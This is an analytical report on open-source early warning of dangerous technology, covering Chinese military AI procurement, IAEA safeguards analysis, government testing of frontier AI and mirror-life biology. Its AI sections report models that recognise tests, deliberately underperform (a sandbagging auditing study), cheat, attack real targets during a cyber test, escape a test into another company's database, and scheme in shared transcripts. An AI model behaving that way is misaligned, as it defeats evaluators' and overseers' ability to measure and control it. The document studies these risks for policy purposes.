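In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for ways to detect American ships and submarines. One described a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to generate deepfakes. Most budgets were small and deadlines were often only three to six months away, which suggests that the projects were experiments and prototypes. None of the requests was for a major weapons system.

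Award notices come after requests and show that a supplier has agreed to provide what the buyer requested. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, with 1,560 different winners. They examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned, and these companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions. Most were not under American sanctions.

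This is useful to an official deciding which exports to license, but it probably overstates how much the Chinese military relies on newcomers. Newcomers compete through open tenders, and McFaul and colleagues point out that a company that does well can go on to win invitation-only contracts, which outsiders don't see. Ownership is also self-reported, and they think many of the supposedly independent firms have hidden state ties. Eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned firms or defence-affiliated research institutions.

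The sums are another reason for caution. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. Either military AI is a tiny part of the budget or most of the spending is outside these notices. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), an earlier study from the same Georgetown centre, CSET, used nearly 350 contracts from 2020. According to CSET's summary, it concluded that Chinese military investment in AI appeared roughly equal to the American military's. Such an estimate depends heavily on assumptions about contracts that outsiders can't see.

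Growth is easier to measure than size, provided the data are collected consistently. The number of award notices for May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 percent, although McFaul and colleagues give it as 16 percent. They excluded January to April because a set of contracts from early 2023 was missing. An analyst who didn't know about the gap would have wrongly concluded that buying had surged.

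This source can also become unavailable. The requests that Probasco and colleagues used are no longer online. For that reason, and because the documents are sensitive, they do not cite individual requests, so other researchers can't easily check their interpretation.

### Equipment, jobs and conversation

A factory needs equipment and materials before it can make anything, so purchases of them can give good warning. The calcium from Bitterfeld was an early example, and anyone can now find similar evidence in customs statistics. A trade atlas in the Journal of Nuclear Materials Management's *Special Issue on Open Source and Geospatial Information Analysis* (2018) maps the flow of goods such as vacuum pumps, carbon fibre, aluminium tubes and beryllium between countries. It reconciles the exporter's figures with the importer's, which often differ.

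Customs codes are broad. The code for carbon fibre that could go into a uranium centrifuge also covers carbon fibre for harmless products. A careful buyer can make a purchase harder still to detect by splitting orders among several suppliers, using middlemen, or hiding it among legitimate purchases.

Researchers' career moves also leave evidence. Rudolf Peierls studied them by checking which German physicists were still teaching, and analysts today have many more records to work with.

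| Source | What it can show | When it appears | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | Skills that a project lacks | Often before the work starts | Secretive employers recruit privately |
| Career moves | Where rare expertise is gathering | Weeks to months after the move | People also move for pay or family |
| Conferences | Unfinished results, and who works with whom | Often months before a paper | Speakers oversell, or leave out the sensitive part |
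| Preprints (papers posted before review) | Full methods and results | Often months before the journal version | Nobody has yet checked them |
| Shared code | Whether outsiders can repeat the work | With the paper or soon after | Popular code may be trivial, and the best may stay private |
| Online forums | What amateurs are attempting | Sometimes before any formal record | People boast, joke and invent |

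One job advertisement or resignation means very little, but it would be worth looking more closely if five specialists in the same narrow technique joined an employer with no known business in it. Once a skilled group releases a working program, people with much less skill can use it, so the release itself can be the warning sign.

The Center for Cyber & Homeland Security's *Trends in Technology and Digital Security* reports that speakers at a 2017 symposium thought official tools focused too much on papers and patents. They argued that new science was increasingly playing out at conferences and on social media. Conferences can be hard to attend. Some foreign meetings only invite people who will share information in return, as the National Academies note, and American rules restrict intelligence officers from joining domestic organisations without saying who they are. The US Navy's research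 office has easier access because it funds scientists abroad and visits their laboratories openly. Its military staff then pass relevant information to intelligence agencies.

### How the nuclear agency combines its evidence

None of these sources is strong enough to rely on alone. The most developed system for combining them is run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

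The agency learned from Iraq that it needed to search open sources. Its inspectors had concentrated on the material Iraq declared, and in 1991 it emerged that Iraq had also been running an undeclared nuclear programme for about a decade. Jacques Baute, then the agency's director of safeguards information, wrote in the Journal of Nuclear Materials Management that open sources in the 1980s would have yielded several indicators. A workshop in 2000 compared what was by then known about the programme with what an analyst could have found before the 1991 war. The participants had the benefit of hindsight, and the workshop also raised doubts about the credibility of the open sources.

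In 1997 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. At the same time, the agency set up a centre to collect and analyse information, according to *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration in the IAEA* (Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, 2016). Its safeguards department added trade analysts after Libya's secret nuclear programme and a black market in nuclear technology came to light in 2003.

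The agency organises its evidence around the Physical Model, a map of the known routes from uranium ore to weapon-usable material. These routes involve steps such as mining, conversion, enrichment, reactor operation and reprocessing. For each step, the model lists observable signs, including special equipment, ordinary equipment with a nuclear use, research topics and waste. Analysts file each document by country and step.

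Suppose a state has declared only a small research reactor. Its chemists publish on uranium fluorides, its imports of vacuum pumps rise, and a satellite image shows a new building with a large power supply. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but on the map all three belong to enrichment, which the state has not declared. The agency can then ask the state specifically about enrichment or, where it has the legal right, send inspectors.

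Each indicator is graded strong, medium or weak. In *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, Renda, Kim and colleagues define a strong indicator as both necessary and sufficient for an activity, a medium one as necessary but not sufficient, and a weak one as neither. Taken literally, the absence of a medium indicator would rule the activity out, even though analysts may have missed the indicator. The scheme also has no grade for a sign that is sufficient but not necessary, such as a leaked photograph. In the journal, the agency's staff define the grades more loosely, by how specific a sign is to one process. That definition seems more useful because it is closer to a likelihood ratio.

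Analysts also estimate how quickly a state could complete each route to roughly one bomb's worth of material. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) sorts routes into those taking two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more. Experts from member states helped define a model secret plant with standard processing times to keep estimates consistent. Shorter routes and more sensitive materials get more inspections. A group of specialists drafts the plan for each state, and several layers of managers review it.

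By mid-2025 the agency had applied its revised procedure to 45 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements. All 45 had accepted the Additional Protocol and had already been cleared by the agency, so the agency started with the easier cases.

The time estimates are the least reliable part. Renda and colleagues cite a study which found that American intelligence could underestimate foreign states' nuclear abilities by as much as five years. A capability that analysts put five years away might therefore already exist. The agency can describe its method in detail, but the method works partly because the physics is well understood and most states have agreed to answer questions. A government watching for a dangerous new idea in biology or AI may have neither advantage.

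Even with both, finding the answer can take decades. The IAEA found uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran and spent years asking about them. Its director general told the board that Iran often failed to answer or gave answers that were not technically credible, and that Iran had tried to clean up the sites. The agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) drew on all the relevant information the agency had and concluded that the sites had belonged to an organised, undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

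### Measuring silence

Georgy Flyorov inferred a secret project from the absence of papers. An analyst can do this more carefully by comparing how much a group published with an estimate of how much it would be expected to publish.

Imagine a laboratory that has averaged eight papers a year on a subject and then publishes only one. If papers arrive at random around that average, the probability of one or none is

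e⁻⁸ × (1 + 8) = 0.003

or 0.3 percent. That looks damning until one remembers how many laboratories the analyst is watching. Among 1,000 such groups, about three would go this quiet by chance every year. The real number would be higher, because groups tend to publish several papers from one project and then none for a while.

The expected number also has to reflect changes in the field's total output on the subject. If that output has halved, the laboratory's expected number falls to four papers, and the probability of it publishing one or none rises to about 9 percent. Papers added late to the database can also produce a false gap in the laboratory's record.

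When a research group stops publishing on a subject, the analyst has to find out what happened to the researchers. The head of the group may have retired, or the grant may have ended. If the researchers are now publishing on batteries, they have probably changed subject. If they have joined a company, it may be keeping their work secret to protect a product. It would be more worrying if they still worked in the same group, still received money and equipment, and published nothing. It would be more worrying still if several groups in one country stopped publishing at the same time while their colleagues abroad continued.

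There seem to be no published figures on how often each explanation is right, so the likelihood ratio has to be a guess. Suppose 90 percent of secret projects cause a silence like this, and only 5 percent of harmless groups fall silent too. The ratio is then 18, which raises a starting probability of a secret project from 0.1 percent to about 1.8 percent. If 60 percent of harmless groups in an industry go quiet for commercial reasons, the ratio is only 1.5 and the probability rises only to 0.15 percent.

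AI companies now withhold some research for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size and training method secret, citing competition as well as safety. A company that stops publishing may have found something dangerous or profitable, or may just have become more cautious about legal risk. Outsiders can't tell which, and this is one argument for requiring AI companies to report to governments.

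Some groups have never published enough for a drop in output to be noticeable. Renda and colleagues warn that literature searches reveal less when a state controls publication, or when a project relies on well-documented methods and industrial staff who have little reason to publish.

### What stays hidden

The IAEA (2026) told its board that it had stopped all its inspections in Iran in February 2026. It could still buy satellite pictures, which showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan that had held highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026). But the pictures couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying or how much uranium was left in the tunnels. The board noted with grave concern that, by June, the agency had been unable to verify the uranium for nearly a year.

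Open sources are also poor evidence of purposes and plans. A purchase record can show that a laboratory bought a fermenter, but not what the director intends to grow in it. Award notices don't show whether the product worked. Very closed states reveal even less. *Improving Data Access and Credibility in Low-Information Environments* proposes studying North Korea partly through its propaganda, which at least shows what the government wants people to believe.

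Intercepted messages, stolen documents and insiders can fill some of these gaps, as Vladimir Pasechnik did for Biopreparat. The IAEA depends mostly on declarations, inspections and open sources, but it can also receive information from national intelligence services. Renda and colleagues list dissident groups and whistle-blowers as other possible sources.

Insiders can also lie. An Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. American intelligence officers had hardly any direct access to him, but the United States presented his account to the United Nations in February 2003 as part of its case for war. He later admitted that he had made it up.

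Open sources are often most useful for checking such accounts. An analyst can find out whether a named scientist exists and used to publish on the right subject, whether the building is where the informant said, and whether anyone ordered the equipment. Intelligence agencies can also use open sources to decide where to direct agents and intercepts, since they have far too few spies to place one in every suspicious laboratory.

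## How do governments watch for dangerous advances in AI?

Scientific papers are a poor guide to the newest AI because a handful of companies do most of the leading work and keep much of it secret. A company's strongest model may not be available to anyone outside it. Delay also matters more in AI than in most sciences. In 2026, British government testers saw the best AI models go, in less than eight months, from sometimes beating a weakly defended simulated network to beating a hardened one in every completed run.

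*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments measure AI systems directly instead of relying on occasional meetings of experts. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark had recently co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They wanted officials to test products for bias and reliability, follow progress on standard tests, log cases of harm, and track who controlled the talent, data and computing power needed for AI. For early warning, they stressed computing power. Language models become predictably more capable when trained with more of it, so an official who knows where the largest training runs are has some idea who will have the strongest model.

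Governments have built some capacity to monitor AI. Britain founded the AI Security Institute in 2023, and within about two years the institute had studied more than 30 leading systems. Laws in Europe and California now impose reporting duties on developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. But non-profits and think tanks still produce much of the best-known data on AI trends and incidents.

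Governments now test AI models before release, which is one of the main ways to get an early warning. This goes further than Whittlestone and Clark proposed. They wrote in a footnote that officials should see no more than an ordinary customer could, which would have ruled out such testing.

| Instrument | Signal event it could catch | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | A new model has a dangerous ability | Models that companies never submit |
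| Tests after release | Users find an ability that earlier tests missed | Misuse can begin on the first day |
| Capability trends | Progress suddenly speeds up | Work that is hard to score |
| Training compute | A new actor starts a very large training run | Efficient methods that need less |
| Reports required by law | A developer discovers a danger or has an accident | Events outside the legal definitions |
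| Incident collection | Dangerous behaviour in real use | Incidents that nobody notices or reports |
| Insider reports | A company hides or plays down a risk | Staff who stay quiet |

### What the British tests found

AISI builds simulated company networks, gives a model a goal, and records how far it gets. The first network a model finished was The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16. But the network had no active defenders, and AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

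So AISI built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The results for the later version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5 come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
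|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

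With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions of Mythos Preview would show a gap as large as 3 against 6 by chance more than a third of the time. The December result is much firmer, because twelve successes out of twelve would be surprising if the model's true success rate were below about 74 percent.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

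*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several limitations of the test: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded, and the network was smaller and simpler than most real ones. It also reports that a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The mistake probably does not explain the whole result, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network. But the test only showed what the models could do against an unattended network, so a company with a good security team might well stop them.

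AISI tested a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November, only days before OpenAI launched it, so officials who learned of the ability from this test had little time to act before release. They did have an earlier hint from OpenAI, which wrote while Astra was still unreleased that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical". At that level, OpenAI assumes under its own framework that a model can attack hardened targets without human help.

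Defenders face a second deadline when somebody releases a similar model for anyone to download, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. In 2025, AISI found that downloadable models trailed the leading ones by 6 to 10 months, and the gap has since narrowed. If that pattern holds, defenders have perhaps half a year to prepare, but AISI cautions that it may not hold for advances as large as Mythos Preview.

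AISI has underestimated how quickly AI's cyber abilities are improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could handle was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models then exceeded that trend too. AISI thinks much of the progress is a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, governments can't rely on watching only the companies that set out to build hacking tools.

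### Models that know they are in a test

A model that recognises a test might hide an ability or behave better than it would in real use, which would make it seem safer than it is.

The second worry arose after AISI's accident in July 2026, when agents in a cyber test acted against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. When AISI replayed the most serious case, telling Claude Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, which suggests that the model wasn't attacking just because it thought the target was fictional. AISI reported that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay but said more often that they were in a test. The lower attack rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the newer models are safer or just more suspicious.

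Evaluators say they can check whether a model's score is reliable. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the American non-profit METR had another AI system review the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose and exposed many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also used a checklist to ask OpenAI whether anything might make the results misleading, and the answers made METR more confident.

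This is a good reply as long as the reasoning is honest and readable and the developer answers truthfully. METR itself said the approach would need considerable work as models improved. AISI tested such checks in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained some models to underperform deliberately, and a second team tried to tell them apart from normal ones but could not do so reliably. A little extra training on correct answers did bring out the hidden abilities, but it also improved some normal models, which made them look as if they had been underperforming deliberately.

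The objection weakens a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability much more than a finding that it has one. A model can fail a task on purpose, but it can't fake breaking into a hardened network in twelve out of twelve attempts.

### Capability trends

METR also publishes the most closely watched measure of AI progress. A model's *time horizon*, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model should complete with a given reliability. METR usually quotes the 50 percent horizon. It fits the results to a curve that can be written as

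probability of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β]

where *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 7 hours or less.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. METR estimates that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase each year.

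Analysts can trust the growth rate of AI time horizons more than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also aren't equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

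Tests also become less informative as models improve. METR's January 2026 suite had only 31 tasks that would take a human eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had guessed in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) took the new estimate as a sign that this guess was much too low. The November estimate of 27 hours is close to the original guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

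The trend is strongest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress on three of the measures it examined, and those three were mostly about programming and mathematics. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A government worried about hacking should take the time horizons very seriously, but they are weaker evidence about tasks that need judgement.

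In November OpenAI disclosed a different kind of trend. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and its *pretraining loss* measures how badly it does this:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the text that actually came next)

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code and argued that companies should share such figures as a basis for common safety standards. METR's analysts found that the loss of OpenAI's best models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster (Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). This means the typical probability that the models gave to the correct text rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent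 a year after it.

That looks like the kind of event governments hope to catch, but it may have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026) pointed out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it fixed the problem, two years of ordinary research and unused computing power could have produced gains all at once. In that case, progress should slow again once the backlog runs out.

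Two broader indices of AI ability show no matching break. To explain the gap, METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, though they call this a hypothesis (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns in later training, when it practises solving problems, as Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also discloses Anthropic's own loss curve. A government that watched only the loss could miss a big improvement, or raise an alarm over a company catching up with its own plans.

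### Computing power and the DeepSeek surprise

Analysts can estimate the computing power behind a language model with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training text

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside an AI model, and training text is measured in tokens, which are short pieces of words. European law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations.

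The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much such a threshold can miss. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that anyone could download. R1 worked through problems step by step and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule above, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's, so it would not have triggered either one automatically. The European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold, but someone has to notice the model first.

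Most of what an analyst needed to predict DeepSeek's R1 was public before its release. DeepSeek had set off a price war in China with a cheap model in May 2024. It showed a preview of its reasoning model that November, two months before R1. In December, its technical report on V3 gave the model's size, the amount of training text and the 2.8 million hours of chip time, which it priced at $5.6 million. Specialists in Chinese AI were already writing about the company. An analyst who combined these facts at New Year could have predicted that a strong, cheap reasoning model would follow within months.

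Outsiders did not know how many chips DeepSeek had, what its failed experiments had cost, or how much it had learned from the outputs of American models. DeepSeek stated in its public report on V3 that the widely quoted $5.6 million covered only the final training run, but many people did not read the report carefully and took the figure for the cost of the whole project.

Most of the information behind the surprise was public, but few people outside the field had weighed it. Spotting the advance beforehand was harder than it looks now, because several Chinese companies released good models in 2024 and an analyst would have had to pick the right one. But doing better would take a few good readers of Chinese technical reports, who would cost much less than recruiting a spy inside the company.

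### What developers must report

In the United States, a 2023 executive order had told companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government. Trump revoked it on the day DeepSeek released R1. California passed its own law later that year, and in December 2026 it and the European Union's AI Act had these main requirements for the most advanced models:

| | European Union | California |
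|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Early notice | Tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that a model will | None |
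| Risk assessment | Test the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a report with each new model; larger developers also publish a safety framework |
| Internal use | No separate regular report | Larger developers send the state summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Incidents | Report serious ones without undue delay | Report critical ones within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
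| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The European notice duty is the best source of early warning in either law because it can apply before training is finished. But the AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market, so a model that a company keeps for its own research may fall outside it. California's law covers internal use, but the state receives only a summary written by the developer.

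California's definition of a critical incident may exclude some early warning signs. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most of the other categories require an injury, a death or catastrophic harm. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and entered another company's database. On a plain reading, an incident like that might not qualify if nobody gets hurt, even though a regulator looking for early signs would want to know about it.

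Insiders can report what the law does not make a company disclose. California protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires larger developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise them. In Europe, whistle-blower protections have covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. Employees need such protections because companies can pressure them to stay silent. Until reporters exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

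### Collecting incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs a Loss of Control Observatory that looks for worrying AI behaviour in public posts. Its researchers screened more than 180,000 transcripts of AI conversations shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They found nearly 700 incidents related to scheming, one of the Institute for Security and Technology's indicators, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold over the period.

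The rise is worth investigating, but it doesn't show how much more often models misbehave. Many people began using AI agents in those months, and agents have more opportunities than chatbots to do something alarming. People also share strange conversations far more readily than dull ones. The 700 incidents were about 0.4 percent of the transcripts, but nobody knows how many uneventful conversations never appeared on X. The total is known for AISI's 10 in 122, though that figure comes from one unusual test.

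An observatory of this kind is more useful for finding behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. Testers can then try to reproduce it and count how often it happens. This works as early warning only if somebody passes the cases on quickly and companies supply the logs that a screenshot leaves out.

### AI that does AI research

Many researchers fear *recursive self-improvement* more than any other warning sign. If AI systems could do most of the work of building better AI systems, each generation might speed up the next, which would leave less time to prepare for every other danger in this section.

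The share of code that AI writes is an obvious sign to watch, but a weak one. Suppose programming takes up 40 percent of a research project, and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4/10) = 1.6

Even instant programming would raise this only to about 1.7, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results. So AI could write nearly all of a company's code without dramatically speeding up progress.

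Better signs would be models that improve by more than the extra computing power can explain, or research projects that need less and less human direction. Another would be several independent measures speeding up at once in more than one company. Company records could show most of this, but outsiders can see very little of it.

Google DeepMind looked for such a speed-up in its own work and reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant one. AI was writing most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

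A few weeks later, METR came to a different conclusion about Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If AI explains more than half of a doubling, it alone has raised the pace by at least 50 percent.

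Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said was to avoid helping competitors. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt the most dramatic forecasts. It compares time horizons projected from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Real research is messier than a test with a checkable answer. But the comparison concerns how much work AI can do alone, and a company's work may still speed up a good deal while people direct every project.

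Both findings may be right, since they concern different companies and use different measures. DeepMind's finding may also have soon become outdated. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. AI is probably already speeding up research moderately in at least one leading company, but the public evidence can't show whether the effect is growing.

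A government could learn more by asking every leading developer for the same few figures each quarter, such as how much computing power goes to research, how many projects run without human direction, and how far its unreleased models are ahead of its public ones. Neither the European nor the Californian law clearly requires such regular reports. Anthropic gave METR inside access voluntarily.

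## How are biology and quantum computing watched?

Biology and quantum computing each have a feared event that is fairly clear, whereas in AI officials still argue about what would count as one. Some biologists fear mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Cryptographers fear a quantum computer powerful enough to break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. Neither exists yet. Analysts can roughly measure how close engineers are to building such a computer, and a replacement for the encryption already exists. Nobody has a comparable measure of progress toward mirror bacteria, or a cure for an infection they might cause.

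### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. It could only come from a laboratory, because evolution would have to reverse all the molecules at once to produce one. This makes monitoring a little simpler than it was with Soviet papers on plague, which could have been ordinary medicine.

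*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024), a paper with 38 authors published in *Science* in December 2024, argued that nobody should create a mirror organism. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to mirror bacteria or not at all. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might not be able to eat them. The group could not rule out lethal infections across many species of plants and animals, including humans. It gave no probability for this and thought the ability to make mirror life was probably at least a decade away.

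One reason to take the warning seriously is that some of the scientists who signed it had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves, and scientists rarely argue for a ban on their own long-term goal. Most of the signatories had also started out sceptical that the risk was large.

Governments had missed earlier chances to investigate the danger of mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that scientists writing in *Science* raised the danger in 1992, but nobody assessed it thoroughly for three decades. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totaling nearly $4 million "to design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that the European Union and China had also shown interest, but could not verify how much they had spent. An official looking for this danger in 2019 would have needed only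 to search the US government's own grants, but nobody had put mirror cells on a list of things to search for.

### Molecules and cells

Six weeks after the warning, Britain's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, chaired a roundtable on the subject. The notes, published by the Government Office for Science as *Mirror life* (2025), distinguish mirror components, such as single proteins, from anything that can copy itself. Components have real uses, such as in drugs that might last longer because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down. A ban on all mirror research would stop that work without making anyone much safer.

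The same line helps analysts decide what to watch. Many laboratories make small mirror molecules for harmless reasons, so a paper about one has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A self-replicating mirror cell would be unmistakable, but it would be the feared event itself and leave no lead time. Analysts therefore need indicators that appear between these two stages.

The plainest warning sign is a stated intention, in a grant application or a pitch to investors, to create a mirror organism. Another is the creation of the first ordinary synthetic cell from non-living parts. The British participants thought that scientists would need this ability before they could make mirror life, so achieving it should shorten estimates of how far off mirror life is, although it would not show that anybody intended to make it. Adamala and colleagues also wanted governments to consider monitoring purchases of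 some mirror building blocks. The roundtable suggested a legal limit on the length of mirror DNA, which would give inspectors a number to check.

Experts disagree about where else research should stop. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists would forbid making a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland that he would not want anyone to make one, but acknowledged that others see a use for it in manufacturing.

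Existing safety rules are unlikely to catch this kind of work by themselves. Many apply only to listed organisms or genetic sequences, and Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues that such criteria are poorly suited to synthetic cells. According to the British notes, current disease surveillance would not detect mirror life either, because its methods recognise only molecules of the natural handedness. It therefore provides no backup comparable to the air filters that detected the first Soviet bomb test.

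### What institutions have done

By early 2026 several American funders had said they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, had added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. WHO said in February that it was following the science. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's March brief, *Mirror Life*, called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. In October a horizon scan for the European Commission's ethics advisers listed mirror life as a long-term issue (Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research*).

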